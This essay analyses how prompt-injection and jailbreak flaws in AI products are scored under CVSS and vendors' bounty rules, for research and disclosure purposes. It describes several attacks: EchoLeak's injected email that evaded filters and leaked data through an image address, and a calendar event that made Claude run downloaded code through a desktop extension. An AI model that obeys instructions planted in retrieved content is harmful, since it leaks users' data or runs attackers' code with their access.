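Under version 3.1, there is a strong case for counting the employee's question as user interaction. FIRST says to choose Required if a user has to "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited", and makes no exception for ordinary actions. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak zero-click, but their threat model assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot for something. Microsoft and NVD still chose None, perhaps because the employee never had to deal with the attacker's email. With Required, NVD's rating would drop from High to Medium and Microsoft's from Critical to High.

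A Low rating for confidentiality loss is harder to defend, because the attacker asked for the most sensitive item available, and one password or acquisition plan could do serious harm. The attack does resemble FIRST's description of Low, since the attacker doesn't know what Copilot will retrieve and can't choose a particular file. But High is the better choice for a company that uses Copilot with confidential material.

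The dispute over scope depends on which component the rater considers vulnerable. If it is the model, the mailbox is a separate component, and scope appears to change when an attack reads mail through Copilot. If it is Microsoft 365 as a whole, the same attack may stay within the original scope.

FIRST's specification includes a database in an application's scope when no other application uses it. This supports Microsoft's case for changed scope, because Outlook and other programs also use the mailbox. The User Guide supports it too, because it treats a web application flaw that affects users' browsers as a scope change, and EchoLeak made the browser send out the data.

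The same guide also supports NVD's assessment. It says that injecting commands into a web application's database usually leaves scope unchanged if the application and database share credentials. Copilot similarly reads the mailbox with the employee's access. In another of the guide's examples, an application already gives users restricted access to shared resources. An attacker who uses the application to reach more of those resources does not change the scope, because a valid path across the boundary already exists.

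NVD's choice fits these examples slightly better. It also keeps the metric informative for agents, which are built to reach other systems. If every tool call counted as a scope change, almost every successful injection against an agent would get the higher score, even if it stayed within the access the user intended.

According to the change log in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft changed the flaw's weakness type in February 2026 from command injection to a broader category that covers harmful output passed to another component. The new category better describes data leaving through an image address. The change didn't affect the score, because CVSS has no metric for the type of flaw.

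The scoring standard leaves unclear whether a misleading answer counts as a loss of integrity. FIRST defines integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", but its descriptions of the High and Low ratings refer to modified data. EchoLeak made Copilot write an answer that hid its source and contained the attacker's image. That made the answer less trustworthy, so Microsoft's rating of Low fits the definition. But EchoLeak changed no stored email or document, so NVD's rating of None fits the descriptions.

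The CVE record doesn't explain either choice. Its one-sentence description mentions only the disclosure of information, which may be why NVD recorded no integrity loss. NVD has worked closely from public descriptions in other cases. For example, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 01/23/2026* (2026), which compares NVD's scores with those of another CNA, shows that NVD raised one flaw's confidentiality loss from None to High on the grounds that the public information listed "no limiting factors". Ravia claims a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity", but the attack he demonstrates steals data without altering any.

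The integrity rating matters much more when an attack leaks no data. Tenable's demonstration against ChatGPT search ended with a manipulated answer. If a rater doesn't count false output as an integrity loss, such an attack has no impact and scores 0. With no user interaction and unchanged scope, it would score 5.3 for a low integrity loss and 7.5 for a high one. A false restaurant recommendation and a false bank account number in a supplier's payment details could justify different ratings, but the rater first has to decide that generated text counts as information whose integrity the product should protect.

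**How complex is an attack on a model?** FIRST's examples of high attack complexity include preparing the target to make an attack more reliable and overcoming advanced protections. EchoLeak involved something similar to both. Its repeated headings made retrieval more likely, and it got past a classifier, a link filter and the restrictions on image domains.

The rater has to assume that the attacker already knows the default defences, and an attack that works repeatedly has low complexity regardless of the skill needed to invent it. Once Aim had written the email, an attacker could have adapted it for other Copilot customers with little effort. Low is therefore reasonable if the email worked reliably. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no success rate. A conventional exploit often works every time under the same conditions, whereas a model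 may follow an instruction in one conversation and ignore it in the next. High is the only value in version 3.1 that covers that kind of unreliability, and it would lower EchoLeak's scores more than counting the employee's question would.

### When the effect is conventional

These difficulties are easy to exaggerate. CVSS works well when an injection has a conventional effect, such as leaking a password, because the formula does not depend on how the attacker got control. The stolen password does the same damage whether it leaked through a badly written web form or a model that followed injected instructions.

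In one of the User Guide's examples, a remote attacker sends a crafted request to a web server, which reveals the administrator's password. The guide scores this 7.5, with the same vector that NVD later gave EchoLeak. Anyone who finds 7.5 too low for EchoLeak would need to explain why leaking a secret through Copilot is worse than leaking an administrator's password through a web server. One possible answer is that Copilot can reach far more information, but that is a familiar kind of argument about impact.

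Tenable's file-name attack on the coding assistant ended with a script running on the victim's computer. Raters have scored code execution for decades, and would normally give it a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. They could still disagree, as they have over older vulnerabilities, about whether the attack is Local or Network. The User Guide classifies malicious files that a user has to open as a Local attack, but a local program that sends sensitive data to an attacker's server as a Network attack. With user interaction required and scope unchanged, the attack scores 7.8 as Local and 8.8 as Network, both of which are High. Tenable itself rated the attack Medium.

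Raters can also score an injection and the flaw it exposes as a chain. The guide's example combines a remote attack that gives limited access, scored 6.3 on its own, with an attack that needs local access but takes over the computer, scored 7.8. The chain scores 8.8 because it combines the first attack's easier starting point with the second's greater impact. Pairing the easiest preconditions with the worst impact is not an error here, because the first attack provides the access that the second needs.

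Microsoft gave a later information-disclosure flaw in Copilot the same vector as EchoLeak, with a score of 9.3, as STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows. This consistency makes the two scores comparable, even if another rater would have scored both flaws lower.

### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) predates EchoLeak by well over a year but addresses several of the problems that the attack exposed. It splits required user interaction into Passive and Active. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, such as visiting a website where an attacker has planted malicious content. Active interaction requires the user to consciously take a specific action with the attacker's material or accept a security prompt.

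EchoLeak fits Passive well, since the employee uses Copilot normally and unknowingly brings the email into the conversation. Claudy Day is probably Active, because the victim submits text that the attacker placed in Claude's prompt box. The file-name attack is Active if the user has to approve the agent's actions. Passive and Active describe the victim's role much better than a choice between None and Required.

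They don't remove the incentive to argue for None. For a remote attack that needs no privileges, changing the rating from None to Passive moves the flaw into a less severe group in the new scoring method. Passive and Active belong to the same group, so changing from one to the other only slightly adjusts the score within that group.

Version 4.0 also adds Attack Requirements, a metric set to Present if an attack's success depends on conditions in the target that aren't there for security. FIRST's examples are winning a race between two processes and getting into the network path between the victim and a server, both of which may take the attacker several tries. A model that only occasionally follows an injection resembles the race, so Present is a plausible value.

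Attack Complexity now covers only the work of getting around security measures. This strengthens the case for rating EchoLeak's complexity High, because the attack had to evade several such measures. A rater could still defend Low, because FIRST also describes low complexity as requiring no "target-specific circumvention", and Copilot's defences were Microsoft's defaults.

Version 4.0 replaces Scope with separate ratings for the confidentiality, integrity and availability losses in the vulnerable system and in any "subsequent" systems that the attack affects. For EchoLeak, a rater could treat Copilot as the vulnerable system and the mail and file stores as subsequent systems, then state how much each one lost. The rater must still decide where Copilot ends. FIRST suggests treating a system as whatever a customer would regard as a product with its own purpose, plus anything that exists only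 to serve it. Copilot is a product by that standard, and the mailbox doesn't exist only to serve Copilot, so the definition favours treating them as separate systems. The vector would at least show where the rater thought the harm occurred, which version 3.1 reduces to one letter.

Under the privileges metric, an account that anyone can create generally doesn't count as a privilege, so the free Anthropic account used in Claudy Day wouldn't lower the attack's score.

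A lookup table replaces the old formula. To build it, FIRST's group sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity, and experts ranked the sets by comparing examples from them. The table gives the score for the most severe vector in each set, and the calculator subtracts a little for less severe ones. The scores still rest on expert opinion, but the experts ranked the combinations more directly. The EchoLeak record has only version 3.1 scores.

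### Flaws that need a particular configuration

Many attacks on agents work only if the customer has enabled a certain tool or permission. Under FIRST's rules for the base metrics in versions 3.1 and 4.0, this requirement should not lower the score, because the rater should assume that the product is in the configuration the attack needs. The rater should therefore score Rogue Agent, the Dialogflow attack, for a chatbot with Code Blocks, whether 5% or 95% of customers have one.

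The User Guide for version 3.1 adds that the configuration must be reasonable. It is unreasonable if someone has deliberately made the product vulnerable, for example by disabling security features, or has used a non-default setting that the vendor says never to use. Version 3.1 also removed version 3.0's mention of configuration settings under Attack Complexity.

The exception is difficult to apply to coding agents. Suppose an attack works only when the user has turned off approval prompts. The prompts are a security feature, so turning them off could count as an unreasonable configuration. But if the vendor advertises this mode for letting the agent work unattended, customers who use it are using the product as intended, and the rater should assume the mode is on. Because the score can depend on the vendor's documentation, vendors have some influence over how others score their products.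 A warning to use the mode carefully wouldn't meet the guide's standard, which requires the vendor to say explicitly that nobody should use it.

Under version 4.0, two raters could also agree on every fact about an agent's settings and still produce different scores. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* gives the example of a file-transfer program that is exploitable only if someone has enabled a protocol that is off by default. It sets Attack Requirements to Present for this case, which would normally lower the score. Tenable's reading is understandable, because FIRST's definition of the metric refers to "deployment" conditions, but it conflicts with FIRST's explicit rule about configurations.

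Customers can use the environmental metrics to adjust a score to their own circumstances. A company that has blocked the route by which data would leave can lower the impact in its own score. It can also rate how important confidentiality is to it. Starting from NVD's 7.5 for EchoLeak and changing only that rating, a company that rates confidentiality low would get 5.7, and one that rates it high would get 9.3. That range is twice as wide as the gap between NVD's score and Microsoft's.

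## What do vendors' own rules treat as severe?

CVSS applies the same metrics to every product, but vendors also write their own rules. These rules determine how a vendor's security team grades a report, whether the finder gets paid, and sometimes whether anyone investigates. Microsoft publishes severity grades for attacks on AI systems. Google and OpenAI publish lists of what their bounties accept, so outsiders have to infer from the lists and the reward amounts how severe each company considers an attack. Anthropic runs separate programmes for flaws in its software and for jailbreaks.

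### Attacks that harm another user

As of June 2026, Microsoft's classification gives a prompt injection that performs privileged actions on another user's behalf the same severity as one that steals that user's data. Both are rated Critical, or Important if they require user interaction. Microsoft also lists injections that only influence what the model writes, but rates them neither Critical nor Important.

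A different table covers attacks that extract information by querying the model, with grades based on how confidential the information is. Getting a model to reveal another user's confidential input is Important, even if the victim did nothing to help, while stealing the same text through a prompt injection that requires no interaction is Critical. A finder who could describe an attack either way therefore has a reason to call it an injection.

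In October 2025, Google opened the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, a bounty specifically for AI products. Kotsovinos and Flynn announced it in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). The top of its eight categories, rogue actions, covers attacks that change "the state of the victim's account or data with a clear security impact", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google pays a base reward of up to $20,000 for a rogue action in flagship products, such as Search, Gemini and the main Workspace apps, and up to $15,000 in standard ones, such as the coding agent Jules. Stealing sensitive data earns at most $15,000, so in its flagship products Google pays more for an attack that changes something than for one that leaks something. Microsoft doesn't make this distinction. Bonuses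 for novelty and report quality can bring Google's top reward to $30,000.

Google's programme also accepts attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment, unlock server-side features without authorisation or cause a lasting denial of service. If ChatGPT were a Google product, the malicious memory that Tenable planted in it would probably count as persistent manipulation. Google pays up to $5,000 for reports of attacks that enable phishing or steal a model, which is among its lowest rewards, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Microsoft, by contrast, rates the theft of a confidential model Critical, the same grade as a zero-click attack on a customer's mailbox.

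OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least half the time. Other harmful actions by an agent qualify only if the report indicates "plausible and material harm", and disallowed actions on OpenAI's own website qualify only if the agent performs them at scale. Reports of users exceeding their permissions go to OpenAI's separate security bounty. The safety bounty announcement contains no severity grades.

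OpenAI increased its bug bounty rewards in November 2026, and the maximum is now $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026). Before bonuses, the limit is $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT and $100,000 for an exceptional find (Schock, *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, 2026).

Anthropic's rules are the hardest to apply to prompt injection, because they don't mention it. Its public bounty policy, in the May 7, 2026 version, covers vulnerabilities in "our infrastructure and code" and excludes issues "related to model content and responses", including jailbreaks and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* doesn't settle whether prompt injection is covered, since its examples are conventional flaws such as misconfigurations and SQL injection.

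An injection works by changing the model's response, which suggests that Anthropic would exclude it, but it may also bypass a control in the code around the model, and that control is part of the infrastructure. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, although it warned that it would probably close many as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix. It therefore makes sense for someone who finds an injection against Claude to report the control that failed and describe the injection as the way they bypassed it.

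### Does Google exclude prompt injection?

Google's AI bug bounty programme covers at least some prompt injections. The press account *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two indirect injections among Google's own examples of qualifying bugs. One is the email-summary attack mentioned earlier, and the other makes Google Home unlock a door. TechRadar also includes prompt injections among the vulnerabilities the programme covers. SecurityWeek's report that "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues" are outside the programme's scope is wrong if taken literally.

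Google's definition of an AI issue also suggests that its bug bounty programme does not exclude every prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, interaction with a language model or another generative AI system must be an integral part of the problem. Excluding every prompt injection would therefore leave the programme with little to cover.

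The mistake probably comes from confusing a technique with its effect. Google's statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, is about "content-related issues", for which Google considers a reward programme the wrong format. It wants people to report those inside the product, with details of the model and the context. An injection is a content issue if it produces strange text in the attacker's own chat, but a rogue action if it unlocks someone else's door.

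Google had drawn much the same line two years earlier. In its table of attack scenarios, Google (2023) accepted injections that are invisible to the victim and change the victim's account, as well as injections into tools whose responses drive decisions directly affecting other users. It excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session.

### The email assistant under four sets of rules

The table shows how each vendor would probably treat a report of the reset-code attack described earlier if the email assistant were its own product. It also shows what would happen if the attack had a different effect.

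| What happens | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email makes the assistant send out the reset code | Critical or Important | Data exfiltration, up to $15,000 | Accepted if reliable | Unclear |
| The email makes the assistant delete the user's mail | Critical or Important | Rogue action, up to $20,000 | Accepted if reliable | Unclear |
| The email makes the summary false | Neither grade | Depends on the consequences | Depends on the harm | Probably excluded |
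| The user extracts the system prompt | Not a vulnerability | Accepted in 2023 if the prompt held sensitive information | Possibly, as proprietary information | Not something it tries to prevent |
| The user gets the assistant to write forbidden text | No severity grade | Excluded | Excluded from the public bounty | Excluded from the public bounty |

Microsoft's rating of the stolen reset code depends on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction. Its example of interaction is "one or more clicks", and it scored EchoLeak as requiring no interaction even though the employee had to ask Copilot a question. Critical is therefore the more likely rating. At its November 2024 rates, Microsoft's Copilot bounty program paid $30,000 for a high-quality report of a Critical injection and $12,000 for an Important one.

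Google's verdict depends on whether its reward panel counts only the assistant's leak of the code or also what the attacker could do with it. The leak alone looks like data exfiltration. But the attacker could use the code to take over one of the victim's accounts, so whoever reports the attack might argue that it belongs in the top category. The panel has committed to paying the highest amount that Google's security and abuse tables allow.

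Several vendors' rules do not clearly cover the false summary. Suppose the attacker's email makes the assistant falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank details. No data leaves the mailbox and the assistant does nothing beyond writing the summary, yet the user may pay a thief. Microsoft has a content category for false information, but it concerns attempts to manipulate "public understanding", and a false statement to one user hardly fits that description. Google's 2023 rules might have covered the case, because the user would rely on the summary to make a decision. OpenAI would have to decide whether giving a false answer counts as an action.

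Microsoft, Google and OpenAI reach similar verdicts on the stolen code and the deleted mail. All three look for an attacker who harms another person, and for an effect more concrete than a model behaving badly. Model theft is the main exception, because it harms the model's owner.

The vendors have a lot of leeway in applying these rules. Microsoft calls its severity tables guidelines, takes ease of exploitation into account, and reserves the right to classify anything the tables don't cover. OpenAI considers unlisted flaws case by case. Anthropic decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. Phrases such as "clear security impact" and "material harm" are also open to dispute, and the company that would have to pay interprets them.

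Vendors need some discretion when products change every few weeks, and they can use it in the finder's favour. But the published rules don't include a record of past decisions, so a finder can't tell from them whether a vendor has treated similar reports alike.

### Jailbreaks and other content problems

Google has given the fullest explanation for excluding jailbreaks. Brown and Jaycox (2024) offered three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, and Google pays only the first person to report a bug. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so eliminating them could be impossible. Brown and Jaycox added that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers had consistently asked Google to include them.

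Only the first reason separates jailbreaks from the injections that Google accepts. Attackers can reword both endlessly, and nobody knows how to make a model immune to either. But the vendor can often define an injection bug as the route by which the harm occurs. If a hundred differently worded emails all steal data through the same unrestricted web tool, the vendor can treat them as one bug and fix it by restricting the tool. Anthropic's bounty similarly pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A jailbreak that produces forbidden text usually has no such route to close, because the text itself is the harm.

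When vendors do assess content, they tend to consider how much it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Microsoft looks at how detailed the response is and how available the information is, and its category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers only information that isn't readily public. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return facts people could easily find with a search engine. Google's 2023 table excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools.

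This test is sensible for a single answer but harder to apply to a model that saves an attacker weeks of work by assembling public facts. Microsoft's category for malicious uses covers that case, because it includes content that significantly reduces the effort or expertise a harmful activity requires.

Outside the ordinary bounties, some jailbreaks earn more than a hijacked account does. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts. Accepted applicants try to get detailed answers to a fixed set of harmful questions about biology, and Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric. Using the same questions for everyone makes submissions easier to compare, which addresses part of Google's objection, but it also limits the programme to biological risks.

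### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June 2026, the lack of an agreed scale for jailbreaks had consequences beyond a bounty dispute. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the closely related Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users.

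*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the finding was minor. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, it named the models, several of them from other companies, so anyone with the original report can repeat the comparison. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

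Soon afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The initial level comes from adding up scores for four factors:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this is zero, scoring stops and the result is 0.
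- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Because severity depends on capability gain, the same jailbreak can be rated differently at different times. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. By that reasoning, the Amazon finding would also score very low if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right.

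Raters assigning a CVSS base score assume that the attacker already knows about the weakness, whereas Anthropic's scale includes a factor for discoverability. A technique that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets 0 for this factor, and a public one gets the full score, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. That is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but it means the rating depends partly on the finder's conduct.

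The calculated level is a minimum, so raters can increase it at their discretion but never reduce it. They might increase it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself or if a fix is unlikely soon. The rule limits the vendor's ability to argue for a lower rating, but less than it seems to, because someone must first score the capability gain, and a score of zero ends the calculation.

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it does not rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a pathogen. Anthropic has invited people who find cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to submit them through the bounty platform HackerOne.

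### Do scope rules define problems away?

Critics can point to rules that tie the finder's reward to whether the vendor fixes a problem or only documents it, even though the attack works just as well after it is documented. Microsoft's Copilot bounty, in its November 2024 version, excluded vulnerabilities that the company addressed by updating the documentation without changing the product. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a risk.

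Vendors also fairly often call an attack normal behaviour. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from AI vendors' bounty and disclosure policies. Prompt injection appeared 14 times and jailbreaks 11. Vendors accepted attacks on models, such as data poisoning and model extraction, in over 80% of cases, but were much less consistent about problems with AI features such as content generation. Seven vendors excluded attacks on the grounds that they resulted from expected model behaviour.

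The study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which make the vendors' case rather well. They distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that require a fix, from abuse risks, which often come from features that should stay. The vendor can only limit how much people exploit those features. For example, an assistant that reads email from strangers will always be exposed to what they write, and the vendor can't remove that exposure without removing the feature.

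A bounty also has practical limits, because someone must reproduce each report, check for duplicates and pass it to engineers who can act on it. According to Brown and Jaycox, about one in six of the first 140 or so reports on Google's generative AI products led a product team to make a change, which was similar to the rate in Google's other programmes. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its separate open-source bounty because it was receiving too many automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026). A bounty open to every jailbreak would presumably attract even more submissions.

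But 0din, a bounty program that covers models from many companies, does pay for jailbreaks. It offers $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's guardrails, $2,500 for using its tools to escape a sandbox, and $15,000 for extracting its weights. It has offered $100 for a system prompt, although it doesn't accept them for some models. These prices lend some support to both sides. Jailbreaks are discrete enough to buy, but 0din values an ordinary one far below an attack on the model's weights or sandbox.

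The vendors' argument holds if it is only about payment, but it fails when a vendor or journalist treats "out of scope" as meaning "not severe". OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A flaw that nobody knows how to fix would be unlikely to meet the second condition. On Anthropic's jailbreak scale, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise the severity. Both rules make sense, because a company can't easily pay for a fix that doesn't exist, and its users are in more danger without one.

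Excluding a finding from a bounty can help the public learn about it, because paid programmes often restrict what finders may say. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Such secrecy is understandable for jailbreaks involving biological weapons, but it prevents outsiders from checking the company's assessments. Google describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", although it pays only finders who give it time to fix the problem before publishing.

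For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's public bounty asks finders to reveal nothing until the company gives written permission. It refers them to HackerOne's guidelines but sets no deadline of its own. Anthropic is stricter with other vendors, setting a deadline for disclosure when it finds flaws in their software. It used to allow 90 days, but *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut this in November to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest.

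## Does a flaw count if the user granted the permissions?

In February 2026 the browser security firm LayerX reported an attack that let an outsider run code on a Claude Desktop user's computer. LayerX rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible CVSS score. Anthropic, which makes Claude Desktop, declined to fix it because the victim had installed the tools involved and allowed them to run.

The dispute concerns Claude Desktop Extensions, which are MCP servers that users can install from Anthropic's marketplace with one click. They run on the user's computer with the user's access, so an extension can read files, use stored credentials or execute commands. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test in which a Google Calendar event contained plain instructions to download code from a public repository and run it. The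 user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude passed the instructions to an extension that runs commands, and the code ran.

According to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic disputed who was responsible but did not dispute these facts.

### What the attack needs

LayerX writes that the attack works "under specific conditions" but doesn't list them in one place. Its report and Anthropic's reply together give these:

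- The user runs Claude Desktop and has connected it to Google Calendar.
- The user has separately installed an extension that can run commands. LayerX names one called Desktop Commander.
- The user has allowed the tools to run without approval prompts. This comes from Anthropic, while LayerX writes only that the attack needs no confirmation prompt.
- The attacker can get an event into the user's calendar. LayerX doesn't explain how, but an invitation is the obvious way. Whether a stranger's invitation appears automatically depends on the user's calendar settings.
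- The user asks Claude to look at the calendar and act on what it finds.
- Claude retrieves the attacker's event, treats the text as a task and chooses the command-running extension to carry it out.
- The computer has the software that the instructions rely on. The test used two developers' tools that many computers lack, although an attacker could probably find commands that work without them.

LayerX's claim that the attack is zero-click and requires no user interaction is questionable, because the user told Claude to act, in words vague enough to cover almost anything. In EchoLeak, by contrast, the employee only asked Copilot a question. LayerX reports no test with a narrower request, such as asking for a list of the day's meetings, so it is unclear how much the attack depends on the vague wording.

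LayerX's case is stronger on how little skill an attacker needs to write the calendar event, since it used no hidden text or special wording. The drawback for the attacker is that the user can read the instructions in the calendar.

### What the 10,000 users and 50 extensions count

LayerX writes that the flaw "impacts more than 10,000 active users and 50 DXT extensions" (DXT is short for Desktop Extensions) but doesn't explain either number. The attack combines a calendar connector with a command runner, and each works as designed, so the 50 can't be a count of extensions that share a bug. LayerX may have counted all the extensions it found on offer and everyone who had installed at least one. If so, the 10,000 includes people with no command-running extension, whom this attack could not harm.

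Others made the number sound more alarming when they repeated it. The OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says the flaw lets attackers "compromise over 10,000 users' systems".

A more useful figure would include only the people who have connected a calendar, installed a command runner and turned off the prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of the 10,000 have a command runner and half of those let it run without prompts. If 40% of that group have also connected a calendar, the attack could reach 400 people. The share might be much higher, since someone keen enough to let Claude run commands unattended has probably connected a calendar too, but the total could not exceed 1,000.

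### Recomputing the 10.0

LayerX's report gives the score without the vector string that FIRST requires alongside it. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who set the score, told Infosecurity Magazine he had used CVSS versions 3.0 and 4.0 (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*).

However, most of the metric values behind a version 3 score of 10.0 can be inferred from the score. A 10.0 is possible only if the attack is remote and low in complexity, needs no privileges or user interaction, and changes scope. Lowering any one of these by a single step limits the score to at most 9.9. The table applies the version 3.1 equations, starting from the worst value for every metric. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

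| Change | Exploitability | Impact | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.887 | 6.048 | 1.08 × 9.935 = 10.73, capped at 10 | 10.0 |
| User interaction is Required | 2.835 | 6.048 | 1.08 × 8.883 = 9.594 | 9.6 |
| Scope is Unchanged | 2.835 | 5.873 | 8.708 | 8.8 |
| Attack complexity is High | 1.620 | 5.873 | 7.493 | 7.5 |

FIRST's wording clearly supports scoring user interaction as Required, since the attack can't start until the user makes a request. The precedent is less clear, because Microsoft and NVD both chose None for EchoLeak, but it is a stretch to extend their reasoning from a user's question to a user's instruction to act.

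The case for unchanged scope is also good. In an example from FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), a malicious document takes over a PDF reader and compromises other files on the same computer. Scope stays unchanged, provided the reader has no authorisation system separate from the operating system's. A Desktop Extension is much the same, because it already has the user's full access. Claude's approval prompts might count as a separate authorisation system, but the user had turned them off, so the attack didn't have to get past them.

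Each side's account of the facts supports the other side's score. LayerX complains that the extensions have no sandbox, but without one the attack has no boundary to cross, which would lower the score. Briefly's *Claude add-on turns Google Calendar into malware courier* mentions that the extensions are marketed as sandboxed, which LayerX disputes. If the marketing were right, an attack that escaped the sandbox would change the scope, and the score would go back up to 9.6.

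A High rating for attack complexity has the least support. A rater can't choose High just because the victim needs two particular tools, since configuration settings don't count under that metric. The remaining argument for High is that Claude might follow the event's instructions only some of the time. LayerX calls the attack reliable but publishes no success rate, and nobody has published evidence that it is unreliable.

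The best-supported score is 8.8, which is High rather than Critical but still describes an attacker running code with the victim's full access. A rater could also call the attack Local, as with Tenable's file-name attack, which would give 7.8, but that label fits a malicious file that the user opens better than a calendar event that Claude itself fetches from Google's servers.

### Why the user's settings hardly affect the score

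As with Rogue Agent, the base score assumes the victim has the setup the attack needs, so it would not depend on how many people had connected a calendar and a command runner. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* bases this score on "the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments".

Risk depends partly on how many people are exposed, and customers can use the environmental metrics to adjust the score for their own setup. A company that bans command-running extensions can set all three impacts to None, which gives a score of 0 under NIST's equations. A company whose developers all use Desktop Commander without approval prompts gets no reduction. Anthropic's point about what users chose to install is therefore a good reason for many customers to worry less, but it doesn't justify a lower base score.

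Turning off the approval prompts might fall under FIRST's exception for unreasonable configurations, but that wouldn't change the score here. With the prompts on, the victim would also have to approve the command. CVSS 3.1 has only one value for required user interaction, so an attack that needs a request and five approvals scores the same as one that needs only the request.

### Anthropic's argument from consent

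When LayerX reported the attack, Anthropic replied that it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, later gave the fullest version of the argument to CSO Online, saying that the security boundary depends on "the user's configuration choices" and the computer's existing controls. On this view, an attack that uses only what the user has allowed would not cross that boundary. The argument relies on assumptions about consent, local tools and third-party software.

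Anthropic says the victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". That is a serious choice, and someone who makes it can't expect to review every command. But the user agreed to let Claude run commands on their behalf, not on behalf of anyone who can send them a calendar invitation.

The user's consent may also have been poorly informed, because users install extensions one at a time, while the danger comes from the combination. The calendar connector can't run code, and a command runner may look safe to someone who expects to write all the instructions. LayerX argues that Claude should ask for explicit consent at least once before it passes calendar data to a tool that can run code, which would give users a chance to consent to the combination.

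Anthropic's own rules for its coding agent support LayerX on this point. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the user has authorised an action. It treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. By default, it also blocks the agent from running code cloned from external repositories, which is almost exactly what LayerX's event made Claude do. By that standard, "take care of it" did not authorise the action, and Anthropic can hardly maintain that it did. A vendor can, however, add a defence without conceding that every product lacking it has a vulnerability.

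The next premise is that Claude Desktop's MCP integration is "a local development tool" that works within the user's own environment. The code does run locally, and operating systems normally give a program the same access as the user who starts it. But an attacker can send instructions over the internet from anywhere. One-click installation and a calendar connector also suggest a wider audience than developers.

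Anthropic also recommends the same caution with MCP servers as with any third-party software. That normally means checking that the publisher is trustworthy and that the program does what it claims. Both tools in LayerX's test could pass those checks. Claude made the mistake by treating text from the calendar as an instruction, and Claude is Anthropic's own product. The advice does apply to the decision to install a command runner at all, which a cautious IT department might refuse.

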